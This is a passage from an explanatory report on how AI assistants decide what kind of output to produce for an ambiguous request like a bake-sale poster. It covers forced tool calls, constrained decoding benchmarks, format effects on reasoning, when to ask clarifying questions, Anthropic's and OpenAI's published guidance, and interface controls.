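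The minimal prompts for sorting text did not list the allowed labels. The models' written replies to them often scored no better than random guessing, because a reply counted only if it contained exactly one of the labels. A model that continued the film review with "a lot of fun" would have failed despite understanding the review.

The researchers also scored the models by which label had the highest probability of coming next. After minimal prompts, these probabilities ranged from about 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻³¹, so the test often compared labels that the model would almost never have written. By this measure, instruction prompts did worse than minimal ones on news topics for every model. Adding two examples for each label gave the most consistent improvement with both kinds of prompt. Pecher and colleagues conclude that vague prompts cause a large part of models' sensitivity to wording, but that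 clear instructions alone don't remove all of it.

These were small models choosing between labels, so the percentages don't apply to posters. The results still suggest that a parent who names the output type can worry less about how they word the rest of the request.

### Forcing the image tool

When a developer gives a model OpenAI's image tool, the model normally decides whether to use it. Setting the `tool_choice` parameter to `{"type": "image_generation"}` forces the model to call the tool, even if the user's message has no verb and no word for a picture.

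A separate parameter, `action`, controls whether the tool makes a new picture or changes one already in the conversation. The model chooses unless the developer sets `action` to `generate` or `edit`. A developer who forces the model to use the tool therefore still has to set `action` to determine whether an ambiguous follow-up, such as "Now make one for the summer fair", produces a new picture or an edit.

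A forced call guarantees that the system will try to make an image, but the user may still not get the right one, because the call can fail or the text model can lose details when it rewrites the request. Google's response-modalities setting has a similar limit.

Forcing the tool for every message would be a mistake in a general chat app. In the earlier invented example, an assistant that always had to draw would make 9,500 unwanted images along with the 500 wanted ones. The setting makes more sense when other evidence already shows that the user wants a picture.

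Forcing a tool call can also make a model skip useful work it would otherwise do first. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, 100 hard competition mathematics problems. It solved 60% when it could write out its reasoning, but only 10% when it had to submit each answer through a tool call. When the call was required, the model filled it in immediately without working through the problem. When Fan made the tool optional, accuracy rose to 57%, but the model used the tool for only 8 of the 100 problems.

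A bake-sale poster needs much less reasoning than a competition problem, but the result matters more for a request like "Make a poster showing how many cakes we must sell to raise $300", where the model has to calculate the number before it writes the image prompt. Some newer models can reason before they produce any visible output, which should reduce the problem.

### Constrained decoding, step by step

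A developer who uses constrained decoding first writes a *schema*, a formal description of the allowed output. Suppose the schema allows a JSON object with exactly one field, "price", whose value is a number. The user writes "Brownies are $2 each", and the correct output is `{"price":2}`.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as a loop. The software finds which tokens the schema allows next and blocks the rest. It then picks one of the remaining tokens according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the output and starts again. For simplicity, the table leaves out spaces and treats each symbol or field name as one token.

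| Output so far | Some allowed tokens | Some blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` | `Here`, `The`, `2` |
| `{` | `"price"` | `"cost"`, `}` |
| `{"price"` | `:` | `,`, `}` |
| `{"price":` | `2`, `3`, `-` | `"`, `$`, `two` |
| `{"price":2` | `}`, `.`, `0` | `dollars`, the token that ends the reply |
| `{"price":2}` | the token that ends the reply | `Enjoy`, `,` |

In the fourth row, the method blocks `$` and `two` because neither can begin a number in JSON. It allows `3`, and even a minus sign, because the schema contains nothing about what brownies cost.

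Blocking tokens changes the probabilities of the ones that remain. If *P*(*t*) is the model's probability for an allowed token *t*, and *A* is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability of *t* is *P*(*t*)/*A*. Suppose that at the fourth step the model gives 60% to blocked tokens such as `"` and `$`, 30% to `2` and 10% to `3`. Blocking raises `2` to 75% and `3` to 25%, so the correct price is still three times as likely as the wrong one.

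The software checks only whether each token is valid, not whether it leads to a sensible answer. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the right answer is 89000 but the model is about to write "89,000". The software blocks the comma, and the model might then write "890000", which is a valid number but ten times too large.

The reply also has to finish. If it reaches its length limit after `{"price":2`, every token so far is valid but the output is not complete JSON.

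Constrained decoding can be faster than unconstrained decoding. The first three rows of the table each have only one allowed token, so the software can add it without running the model. Guidance, a program that uses this shortcut, took about 6 milliseconds per token in one of Geng and colleagues' tests, compared with 15 without constraints. Outlines, another program, took about 30.

### How often replies fit the format

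Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 real schemas and tested six constrained-decoding systems on most of them. The first two columns of figures below show how often a small Llama model's output fitted the schema, without constraints and with Guidance. The last two show how many schemas OpenAI's system accepted and how often its output fitted the ones it accepted.

| Schemas | No constraint | Guidance | OpenAI accepted | OpenAI fitted, if accepted |
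|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| GitHub, easy | 65% | 86% | 30% | 97% |
| GitHub, medium | 38% | 69% | 13% | 92% |
| GitHub, hard | 13% | 41% | 9% | 100% |

Written instructions alone worked fairly well for simple schemas and badly for complicated ones. OpenAI's system was reliable but rejected most of the GitHub schemas. Developers can at least see these rejections, so a program that accepts a schema but enforces only some of its rules is riskier. XGrammar let through invalid output at least once in 38 of the 45 categories of an official test suite, while Guidance did so in one.

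The benchmark comes from the same software project as Guidance, which ranked first overall, so there is reason for some caution about the ranking. The figures are also nearly two years old, and the companies may support more schemas now.

*StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of formats, including code that a computer turns into a picture. An assistant could make a poster this way, by writing a web page or a vector drawing. Across 18 formats, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 75.58 out of 100 on average. Every model scored above 95% when writing Markdown or HTML from a description and below 50% when writing Mermaid, a language for diagrams. The scores come from models that are now old, and they combine valid syntax, required content and, for visual formats, how correct the picture looks, so they aren't rates of format compliance.

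More recent results show that constrained decoding still helps open models. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on only 14 tasks. With constrained decoding, every model's output fitted the schema on all 14. Without it, the output of the two weakest models fitted the schema on 11 tasks each (78.6%), and the best model's output fitted it on all 14.

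### Valid output with the wrong contents

In Chavan's tests, two of the models found the right prices on a receipt but wrote them as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Constrained decoding fixed this completely because only the format was wrong.

Another task required two tool calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model wrote only the search call. Constrained decoding made no difference, because the schema accepted a list with one call. A slightly larger model wrote both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." with nothing after the numbers.

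Larger models also produce valid output more often than correct output. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a passage, a question and a schema for the answer. GPT-5.4's replies fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the correct ones, and only 46.9% of its replies had every value right.

Under the strict scoring, a model that wrote "United States" instead of "American" got no credit for that value, and items in a different order counted as wrong. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%. The ranking includes Interfaze-Beta, which appears to come from the authors' company, but all the leading models had a large gap between validity and accuracy. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

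A developer who checks only whether the output is valid would miss all these errors. If a bake-sale price list has the brownies at $3 instead of $2, the parent probably won't know until a customer points it out.

### Whether format limits harm reasoning

Constrained output might also be less accurate than free text, because the model has to solve a problem and follow a format at the same time. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported large losses on reasoning tasks. The table shows its results for school mathematics problems. In the last column, the prompt also specified the answer's fields.

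| Model | Free text | "Reply in JSON" | JSON with specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Some of this loss probably wasn't a failure of reasoning. About 60% of Claude's JSON replies on this test had parsing errors, so a program could not read them properly. On a different task, joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5's JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning. Because a model writes from left to right, it had to answer before working through the problem. Format limits sometimes improved accuracy on tasks with fixed categories, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses.

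#### The replies

In November 2024, Kurt responded in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that works on constrained decoding, arguing that the comparison was unfair because the prompts differed. One of the JSON prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better-matched prompts, and constrained output scored slightly higher on all three: 78% against 77% on the mathematics problems, 77% against 73% on the letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking objects as people swap them.

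The company has an obvious interest in this result, but Geng and colleagues also found small gains when they used Kurt's prompts with a newer Llama model. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) reproduced Kurt's findings for Llama and then tested GPT-4o-mini. On the mathematics and letter tasks, constrained and free answers scored about the same. On the swapped objects task, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with constrained decoding. When the prompt included three worked examples, the gap widened, with scores of 92.7% and 65.9%. Better prompts therefore removed most of the loss that Tam and colleagues reported.

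#### Newer tests

The early studies often changed the prompt and the decoding method together. Lee and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They gave six open models mathematics, science and logic problems, first in free text, then with a prompt that requested a format, and then with the same kind of prompt plus constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format. Average accuracy was 61.5%, 57.3% and 55.7%, respectively. Most of the loss came from requesting the format.

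Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, performed almost as well on average when the prompt requested a format, and sometimes better. But when constrained decoding forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points. In the space for the answer, it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It had no such problem with JSON, so Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had concentrated on JSON.

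Fan's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 seem to contradict this, probably because Fan used a more complex format. On hard mathematics problems, Haiku's accuracy fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% in JSON, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Lee and colleagues asked for two fields, the reasoning and the answer, whereas Fan's main schema took 1,774 characters to describe and included fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. With a simpler schema, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-text score in the same experiment.

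A length limit also caused much of Haiku's loss by cutting off 49% of its JSON replies. When Fan quadrupled the limit, accuracy recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini is a clearer example of a format interfering with reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 62.3% to 34.3% even though none of its replies were cut off, and a higher limit barely helped.

It is less certain that strong models are immune. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed the same, but the cause is unconfirmed.

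#### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A developer can avoid most of the loss by letting the model solve the problem in free text and then asking it to put the answer into the required format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Letting the model reason privately before answering improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but reduced it in 11. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes doing both steps in a single reply, with the format constraints applied only after the model writes a trigger token.

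The two-step method also helped with writing, which is closer to what the parent needs. When Lee and colleagues asked for pieces of writing in LaTeX, another model judged them worse, even after the researchers removed the LaTeX commands. One small Qwen model's score fell by 13.7 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, and by 6.1 when it wrote plain text first and then converted it. Private reasoning did not help here. This supports writing the text first and requesting the format second for a poster with more than a few words.

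### The bake-sale request stated three ways

The parent's original message was "A poster for our school bake sale on Saturday".

The parent can state the output type in words by writing "Draw a poster for our school bake sale on Saturday and give it to me as an image." This works in any assistant that can make pictures, without access to any settings. If the assistant still replies with text, the parent can be fairly sure that vague wording wasn't the cause.

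The parent sends the original message unchanged. The developer's app adds `tool_choice` to force the image tool, sets `action` to `generate`, and requests a portrait poster of 1024 × 1536 pixels. The parent should get a picture, but it may leave out the time and place or show invented ones because the message didn't include them.

Constrained decoding can produce the text for a poster, but not the picture itself. The developer writes a schema with fields for a headline, a day and a place, and the app inserts the values into a poster template and saves it as a PDF. The output might begin `{"headline":"School Bake Sale","day":"Saturday","place":`. The parent never mentioned a place, but if the schema requires text there, the software blocks the closing brace until the model writes something, and the model could invent "School Hall". The developer can prevent this by also allowing `null`, meaning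 no value, and having the app ask the parent for the place before it makes the PDF.

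## When a system should ask, assume or show alternatives

An assistant can't guess where a bake sale will take place, so it has good reason to ask when the location is missing. The decision is harder when the output type is missing, because the assistant may well guess it correctly, in which case a question would waste the user's time. Whether to ask depends on how often the assistant would guess correctly, how much asking would improve those odds, and how much trouble mistakes and questions cause.

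### The value of a guess and of a question

*2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (Whitten, Chen and Baddam, 2026) examines whether to ask or assume in a system that follows written instructions to place coloured blocks on a grid. Many of the instructions deliberately omit a colour or a number of blocks. Before building, the system may ask one question of an "architect", another language model that has access to the intended structure. The system gains 10 points for a correct build, loses 10 for an incorrect one, and loses 5 for asking a question.

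If *p* is the chance that a guess is right, guessing earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points. If *q* is the chance of a correct build after asking, asking earns an average of 20*q* − 15 points, which includes the 5-point deduction for the question. Asking is therefore better when it raises the chance of a correct build by more than 25 percentage points. If asking always led to a correct build, the system should ask whenever it was less than 75% sure of its guess.

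When the number of blocks was missing, the system could copy the height of a neighbouring stack or assume three. These guesses were right about 65% of the time. Because that is below 75%, Whitten and colleagues had the system ask. But vague questions, such as "How many blocks should be in the stack?", got wrong answers 23% of the time. The architect had a list of block positions but had never seen the instruction, so it couldn't tell which stack the question meant. The table assumes that a wrong answer always spoils the build and a right answer always saves it.

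| What the system does | Chance of a correct build | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Always assumes three blocks | 53% | 0.6 |
| Guesses from nearby stacks, or assumes three | 65% | 3 |
| Asks a vague question | 77% | 0.4 |
| Asks a question that always gets the right answer | 100% | 5 |

The vague question leads to more correct builds than the 65% guess, but the improvement is too small to justify asking. A question has to succeed more than 90% of the time to be a better choice than that guess. Whitten and colleagues improved their question by naming the colour of the blocks, so that the architect could find the right stack and count.

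A parent knows what they asked for but may not know the assistant's vocabulary. The question "What output format would you like?" could get a poor answer from someone who has never thought about the difference between a PDF and an image. "Will you print this or post it online?" is easier to answer, and the assistant can work out the format from the reply.

A question can also fail by leaving too many possibilities open. Suppose that people who send the bake-sale message want an image 40% of the time, a printable file 30%, wording 20% and advice 10%. Under the block-building rules, an assistant that always makes an image scores −2 on average. If it first asks "Do you want a finished poster or some text?", it can make an image for the first group and write wording for the second. It then succeeds 60% of the time, but the penalty for asking brings its average score to −3, which is worse than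 not asking. Asking "Wording, picture, file or advice?" carries the same penalty but distinguishes all four requests, so the assistant scores 5.

When it can ask only one question, Whitten and colleagues' system asks about a missing colour rather than a missing number, because colours are harder to guess. By the same reasoning, an assistant that wants to ask the parent only one question might do better to ask for the time and place of the sale and guess the output type.

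### How much the questions helped

Whitten and colleagues also tested the system with its questions turned off. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 76.7%, but the scores were less favorable to asking questions.

The full system averaged 947 points over 160 rounds. At 94.6% accuracy, it would have scored about 1,427 without the penalty for questions, so it must have lost about 480 points by asking about 96 questions. It asked a question in about three rounds out of five. With no questions and 76.7% accuracy, it would have scored about 854, so asking questions produced a net gain of only about 93 points, or 11%.

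On average, each question raised the chance of a correct build by about 30 percentage points, slightly more than the 25 needed to offset the 5-point penalty for asking. With a 6-point penalty, asking and never asking would have scored almost the same. The 5-point penalty was a design choice, and nobody has established a comparable penalty for interrupting a parent, so the experiment is better evidence for the method than for asking more often.

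Many of the remaining errors also involved wrong answers. Over 12 runs, the full system built 104 structures incorrectly, and in 57 of those cases the architect had given it the wrong colour. Some of these wrong answers were deliberate, since the benchmark includes an architect that is sometimes unreliable. People can also give wrong answers, as when a parent asks for an image and then discovers that the school office only prints PDFs.

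In this system, ordinary code, not the language model, decides when to ask. It checks whether the instruction leaves something out and whether the context supplies it. For example, if the instruction mentions only one colour, the code may reuse it. A developer of a poster app could write similar checks, such as whether the parent has selected image mode, attached a picture or mentioned printing, and have the app ask only if none of them shows which kind of output the parent wants. Such rules are easy to inspect, but they will miss any clue the developer didn't think of.

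### What a wrong output type costs

Every mistake in the block-building test carries the same penalty, but some mistakes about output type are more serious than others. An unwanted video may take minutes to produce, while an unwanted edit to the parent's own file may take much longer to repair.

Let *W* be the time lost to a wrong guess and *C* the time taken by a question. Asking saves time on average when

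(*q* − *p*)*W* > *C*.

If asking always leads to the right output, the assistant should ask when the chance of guessing wrong is above *C*/*W*. All the times in the table are invented, including the 20 seconds for reading and answering a question.

| What the assistant would produce | Time lost if it is wrong | Ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above |
|---|---|---|
| A short chat reply | 15 seconds | Never worth asking |
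| An image | 1 minute | 33% |
| A video | 10 minutes | 3% |
| An edit to the user's file, with no way to undo it | 30 minutes | 1% |

An assistant that follows this table would answer most vague requests for text immediately but would ask a question before acting on nearly every vague request that might call for a video. It would not need to ask about "Make a 30-second video for our bake sale", because there is almost no chance of guessing the output type wrong.

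How an app handles mistakes can change the answer more than the model's skill does. With a reliable undo button, the parent could reverse an unwanted edit in seconds, which moves the edit from the bottom of the table to the top. If the parent doesn't notice the edit until 200 posters have come back from the printer, the 30-minute estimate is far too low.

Even in a chat reply, a wrong guess probably does more harm than wasting the time it takes to read. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to do worse when requirements arrive over several messages. The answer to a clarifying question also arrives in a second message, but at least the conversation then contains no wrong attempt.

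### Cheaper ways to find out

An assistant can produce something that takes little work, explain what it assumed and offer the alternative, rather than asking first or committing itself to a guess.

Suppose 60% of parents who send the bake-sale message want an image and 40% want wording. An image takes a minute to make, wording takes almost no time, reading and sending another message takes 20 seconds, and scrolling past unwanted wording takes 5 seconds. The table shows how much longer each approach takes than it would if the assistant always knew what the parent wanted.

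| What the assistant does | Parent wants an image | Parent wants wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which they want | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Makes an image | 0 seconds | 80 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Writes the wording and offers an image | 20 seconds | 0 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Writes the wording, then makes an image | 5 seconds | 0 seconds | 3 seconds |

Making the image is the slowest approach, even though most of these parents want an image. Writing the wording is wrong more often, but a wrong guess wastes so little time that it is still better than asking. An assistant that chooses the most probable output type may therefore choose badly. This is a decent argument for chat text as a default, and it doesn't depend on how often people want text.

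The argument depends on the offer, because without it some parents will go elsewhere for an image, which takes far more than 20 seconds. In the tests described earlier, research agents usually went ahead without asking a question or stating an assumption.

Producing both types is fastest for the parent in this example, partly because a poster needs wording anyway. But the company has to pay for images even for the 40% of parents who didn't want one, and the approach gets worse as the number of possible outputs grows. It doesn't work for actions, since an assistant can't both send an email and not send it.

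When an output is slow to produce, an assistant can show a preview instead of asking a question. Before making a video, the assistant could produce one still frame and label it "opening shot of a 30-second video". A parent who wanted a poster would see the misunderstanding at once, and a parent who wanted a video could object to the colours before waiting ten minutes. A preview takes longer than a question, but it may get better answers, because people often find it easier to recognise what they want than to describe it. Before making an edit, the assistant can show the proposed change and wait for approval.

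### What Anthropic wants from Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so replying with one word may be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want substantive changes to its content, so making them would be too liberal.

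A system can also interpret a request too literally or too liberally when choosing what type of output to produce. Answering "Can you draw a poster?" with "Yes" is too literal. If a user asks for "A poster for our school bake sale on Saturday", making the poster and emailing it to every family at the school is much too liberal.

Claude should also consider standards that users would not think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. The output type is often such a standard. A parent with a price list open in a spreadsheet probably expects new prices to go there, and might be puzzled if Claude asked. Claude should also pay attention to the user's larger aim, but this doesn't permit it to do everything that might help. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, Askell and Carlsmith want it to point them out but not necessarily fix them. Similarly, if a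 parent asks Claude to make the date larger and it notices that a cake's name is misspelt, it should mention the misspelling.

Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude "should ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity", but they also say that asking more clarifying questions than necessary on simple tasks where Claude acts for the user would make it annoying and less useful. They do not define genuine ambiguity. Under the expected-value approach, ambiguity could count as genuine if the readings call for different outputs and choosing the wrong one would be worse than asking. The bake-sale message always meets the first condition. It meets the second if Claude is about to change a file, but probably not if it is about to write a few lines in a chat. In its instructions for its consumer apps, Anthropic similarly tells Claude to attempt an ambiguous query before asking about it.

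Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, but they accept that rules make more sense when errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical. The same division is reasonable for output types. A developer could leave the choice between prose and a table to Claude's judgement and still have a firm rule against overwriting a user's file without permission.

Anthropic provides two sample system prompts that developers can use to make a Claude model either act by default or hold back. Acting by default suits an editor where the user can see and undo each change, while holding back suits a shared file that other people may copy or print before anyone spots a mistake. Neither prompt depends on clarifying questions. A model that holds back can preview a change by describing it before making it.

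### What OpenAI wanted in 2025

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, discusses messages that contain no instruction. A user may want an explanation of a pasted error message, a fix for pasted code with failing tests, or a description of an uploaded image. The model has to infer what the user wants done as well as what the response should contain, and it can usually do so from the material itself.

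If the user's intent is still unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", stating assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. A robust answer is presumably useful under several readings of the request. Wording for the bake-sale poster partly qualifies, since a parent can paste it into a design, take ideas from it or ask the model to turn it into an image. The model should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and should avoid trivial questions.

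The guidance is more cautious when the model takes actions. The model should then minimise "expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding", which is close to the calculation above but focuses on damage that can't be undone. In one of OpenAI's examples of a misunderstanding, an assistant told to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the files.

A longer example shows what the company would prefer. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and to delete six months of old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show a list of the newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them so that mistakes are easier to undo. The user's request was clear about what to do but not about which emails it covered, and the assistant could reduce the risk without resolving all of that doubt.

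In another example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the assistant to book everything. Before booking, the assistant lists its plan and asks whether it is right. The plan assumes non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, neither of which the user mentioned. The user can approve or correct the whole list in one reply instead of answering a separate question about each detail. An assistant could do the same before sending a bake-sale poster to a printer, by listing the paper size, the number of copies and the price.

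#### The cost of asking too often

A fixed penalty per question leaves out the effect of interruptions on later answers. OpenAI warns that users asked to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything automatically. In the terms used above, each unnecessary question lowers *q* for the ones that matter. A parent who has clicked "yes" nine times to approve a font or a colour may also click "yes" to overwriting last year's poster.

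OpenAI wants the user and the assistant to share an understanding of what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. A good agreement resolves the doubts that matter most and prevents needless interruptions. It can be built into the product. In one example, the user has turned on a setting that applies code automatically, so when they ask ChatGPT to fix a bug, it changes the code in their editor without asking whether they wanted advice or an edit. With the setting off, the same request might reasonably get a suggestion.

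OpenAI also tells the model to lean toward assuming that the earlier context still applies when it is hard to tell whether the user has changed the subject, considering cues such as how much time has passed. If a user writes "Now make one for the summer fair" a minute after the bake-sale poster, the model should therefore make another poster. The rule doesn't settle whether to edit the old picture or start again.

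#### Defaults as best guesses

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess". They are meant partly to make the model predictable, so that people know what they will get without writing detailed instructions. Users and developers can change the format, tone and depth. Context alone can override the weakest defaults, while others change only with an explicit instruction.

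The calculations above leave out the value of predictability. If an assistant always answers the bake-sale message with wording, parents who want an image will soon learn to ask for one. If it gives wording one day and an image the next because its estimates have shifted slightly, it may guess right more often, but parents may find it harder to learn when they need to specify what they want.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what they will do with the output. It expects ambiguity to cause more serious problems as models become more capable and act more independently.

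### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explained that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A request that doesn't specify an output type is a minor example.

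*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the changes. The table uses both as sources for the new version.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear requests | Give a robust answer or a safe guess; state assumptions and ask as appropriate | Cover every reading if possible; ask as needed or offer a safer alternative |
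| Evidence about what the user wants | Wording, context and any available history | A new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context |
| Controlling side effects | A rule that users cannot override | A default that users can explicitly override |
| Style | Detailed guidance | Most of the detailed guidance removed; style adapts to the user |

The guidance on unclear requests has changed more in emphasis than in substance. Covering every reading is much like giving a robust answer, and it takes little effort for text. For example, an assistant can write the wording for a poster and add two lines of design advice. The qualifier "if possible" matters more for images and videos, because making every plausible output would be slow and expensive.

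The new guidance on context should help a model choose the output type, since someone who has asked for a PDF every week probably wants another one. But according to Mowshowitz, the model should not generalise too far from a user's history or let it override the details of the current request. A parent who usually wants images but now writes "Write the wording for a poster" should get wording.

Removing most of the style guidance may make the format of replies fit individual users better, but also harder to predict. Predictability was one of the reasons OpenAI gave in March for having defaults.

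The change to the rule on side effects matters most for edits and other actions. Users could not switch off the requirement to minimise side effects in the old version, but now the parent could presumably tell the assistant to change a file without checking first. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

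Under the new version, the model should also check with the user about a clear request if it expects that the user would not endorse it on reflection. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. Similarly, if a parent asks for a public poster with all the volunteers' home addresses, the output type is clear, but a short question would still be worthwhile.

OpenAI does not want a model that follows instructions only literally, or one that "privately decides" what a person really wants. Askell and Carlsmith similarly tell Claude not to make too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants. Both companies reject these extremes, but neither gives a threshold for the cases in between.

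Examples could help fill that gap, but Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new ones, several independent reasons support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do when the decision is close. The email clean-up in the 2025 version has a similar weakness, because deleting months of someone's email is obviously risky. A more informative example would be a request where an image and a printable file are about equally likely to be what the user wants, and either would take a minute to make.

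Models may also behave differently from what the published guidance describes. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that those models do not yet fully follow the new version. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

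## How interfaces let people choose the output type

An app depends less on the model's judgement if people can choose the output type themselves. For example, a parent who presses a "Create image" button before typing "A poster for our school bake sale on Saturday" doesn't need to say in the message that they want an image. But the button only helps a parent who notices it, understands what it does and already knows they want an image.

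### Why people find it hard to state what they want

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) describes a "gulf of envisioning" between what a person initially intends and a prompt that would get a good result from a language model. The paper divides this gulf into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing which tasks the model can do, the instruction gap is not knowing how to ask for them, and the intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the output. For example, a parent might not realise that the assistant can make a PDF, might not know which words to use to ask for one, or might be unable to imagine whether the result would be good enough to print.

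The idea builds on Donald Norman's seven-stage model of how people use machines, in which a person sets a goal, forms an intention, and then works out which actions will achieve it. Designers of ordinary software have mostly assumed that users already have an intention. Someone who clicks "Bold" in a word processor already intends to make text bold, and the button shows that the program can do it. A chat box accepts any request but shows very little about what is possible, so users have to form a detailed intention and put it into words.

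Subramonyam and colleagues give the example prompt "Write a toast for Taylor". A better prompt would include the fact that Taylor is a close friend who is retiring, and would ask for about five minutes of warm and funny remarks that mention golf. People can add such details after seeing a first attempt, but the researchers warn that this can turn into slow trial and error. They also cite evidence that people fixate on the first examples they see. If a system writes the wording first and offers an image afterwards, a parent who sees decent wording may therefore stop thinking about other kinds of poster.

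The paper is mainly theoretical and doesn't measure how common each gap is. A review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), still describes users as consistently leaving too much out of their prompts, but it cites a 2023 study for this, so it doesn't show how much newer models have helped. The review recommends both making models easier to guide and improving their understanding of users.

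### Commands, menus and buttons

The table compares five kinds of control, with examples from Mistral's *Generate images* and from OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*, *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT* and page on writing blocks. OpenAI has removed the canvas editor from its newer models, but it is a useful example because it had so many controls.

| Control | Example | What the user must already know | What happens with later messages |
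|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase in the request | "Use canvas" in ChatGPT | That canvas exists and what it is called | The phrase sets nothing permanently, but it stays in the conversation |
| A typed command | "/" and then "canvas" in ChatGPT | That "/" opens commands, and which one to pick | The canvas stays available for further edits |
| A tool menu | "Image generation" in Mistral's assistant | That images need a tool, and where to find it | The tool stays on for the rest of the session |
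| A separate page | "Images" in ChatGPT | That ChatGPT has a page for images | The user can keep asking for changes to the image |
| Buttons on the reply | "Open editor" or "Download" on a ChatGPT draft | Nothing in advance | Each press applies to that draft |

A menu helps with the capability gap by listing what the assistant can make, and short descriptions help further. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google included a line about each tool when it added its tools menu to the small Gemini window that opens over other Android apps. "Create video: Bring ideas to life" is easy to understand, but "Canvas: Vibe code apps or create docs" is less helpful to a parent who has never heard of vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI.

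Menus can also require technical knowledge. For charts, Mistral recommends its assistant's Code Interpreter tool over "Image generation" because Code Interpreter draws them accurately from the data. A parent who wants a chart of last year's cake sales might reasonably choose "Image generation" without knowing how each tool makes pictures.

A separate page can offer more guidance. OpenAI's Images page has templates for things like posters and logos. After the user picks a template and adds some details, ChatGPT may ask about choices such as visual style, and the user can answer by selecting an option or typing. This narrows the instruction gap considerably for a parent who opens the page, because they can recognise a style they like without knowing its name.

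Buttons on a finished reply require the least knowledge because they appear next to something the user can already see, but they offer only the changes that designers anticipated. OpenAI describes buttons that copy a draft, download it, open it in an email app or save it as an editable page, but none that turns the text into a picture. Gemini users can export a picture to a document or, with a paid plan, have a stronger model redo it, according to Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*.

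Some controls ask people to choose the kind of job instead of the output type. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes a switch in ChatGPT between Chat, for questions and quick help, and Work, for finished products such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. A parent who wants a poster doesn't have to know any file formats, but does have to know whether a poster counts as a quick request or a finished product. OpenAI advises against using Work for everything because longer tasks can take more time and use more credits.

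Having more than one way to reach the same output is useful. In the forum thread *Image generator disappeared. Missing from tools menu*, a ChatGPT user reported that the image option had vanished. Other users replied that typing "/" or asking for an image still worked.

#### Permission and force

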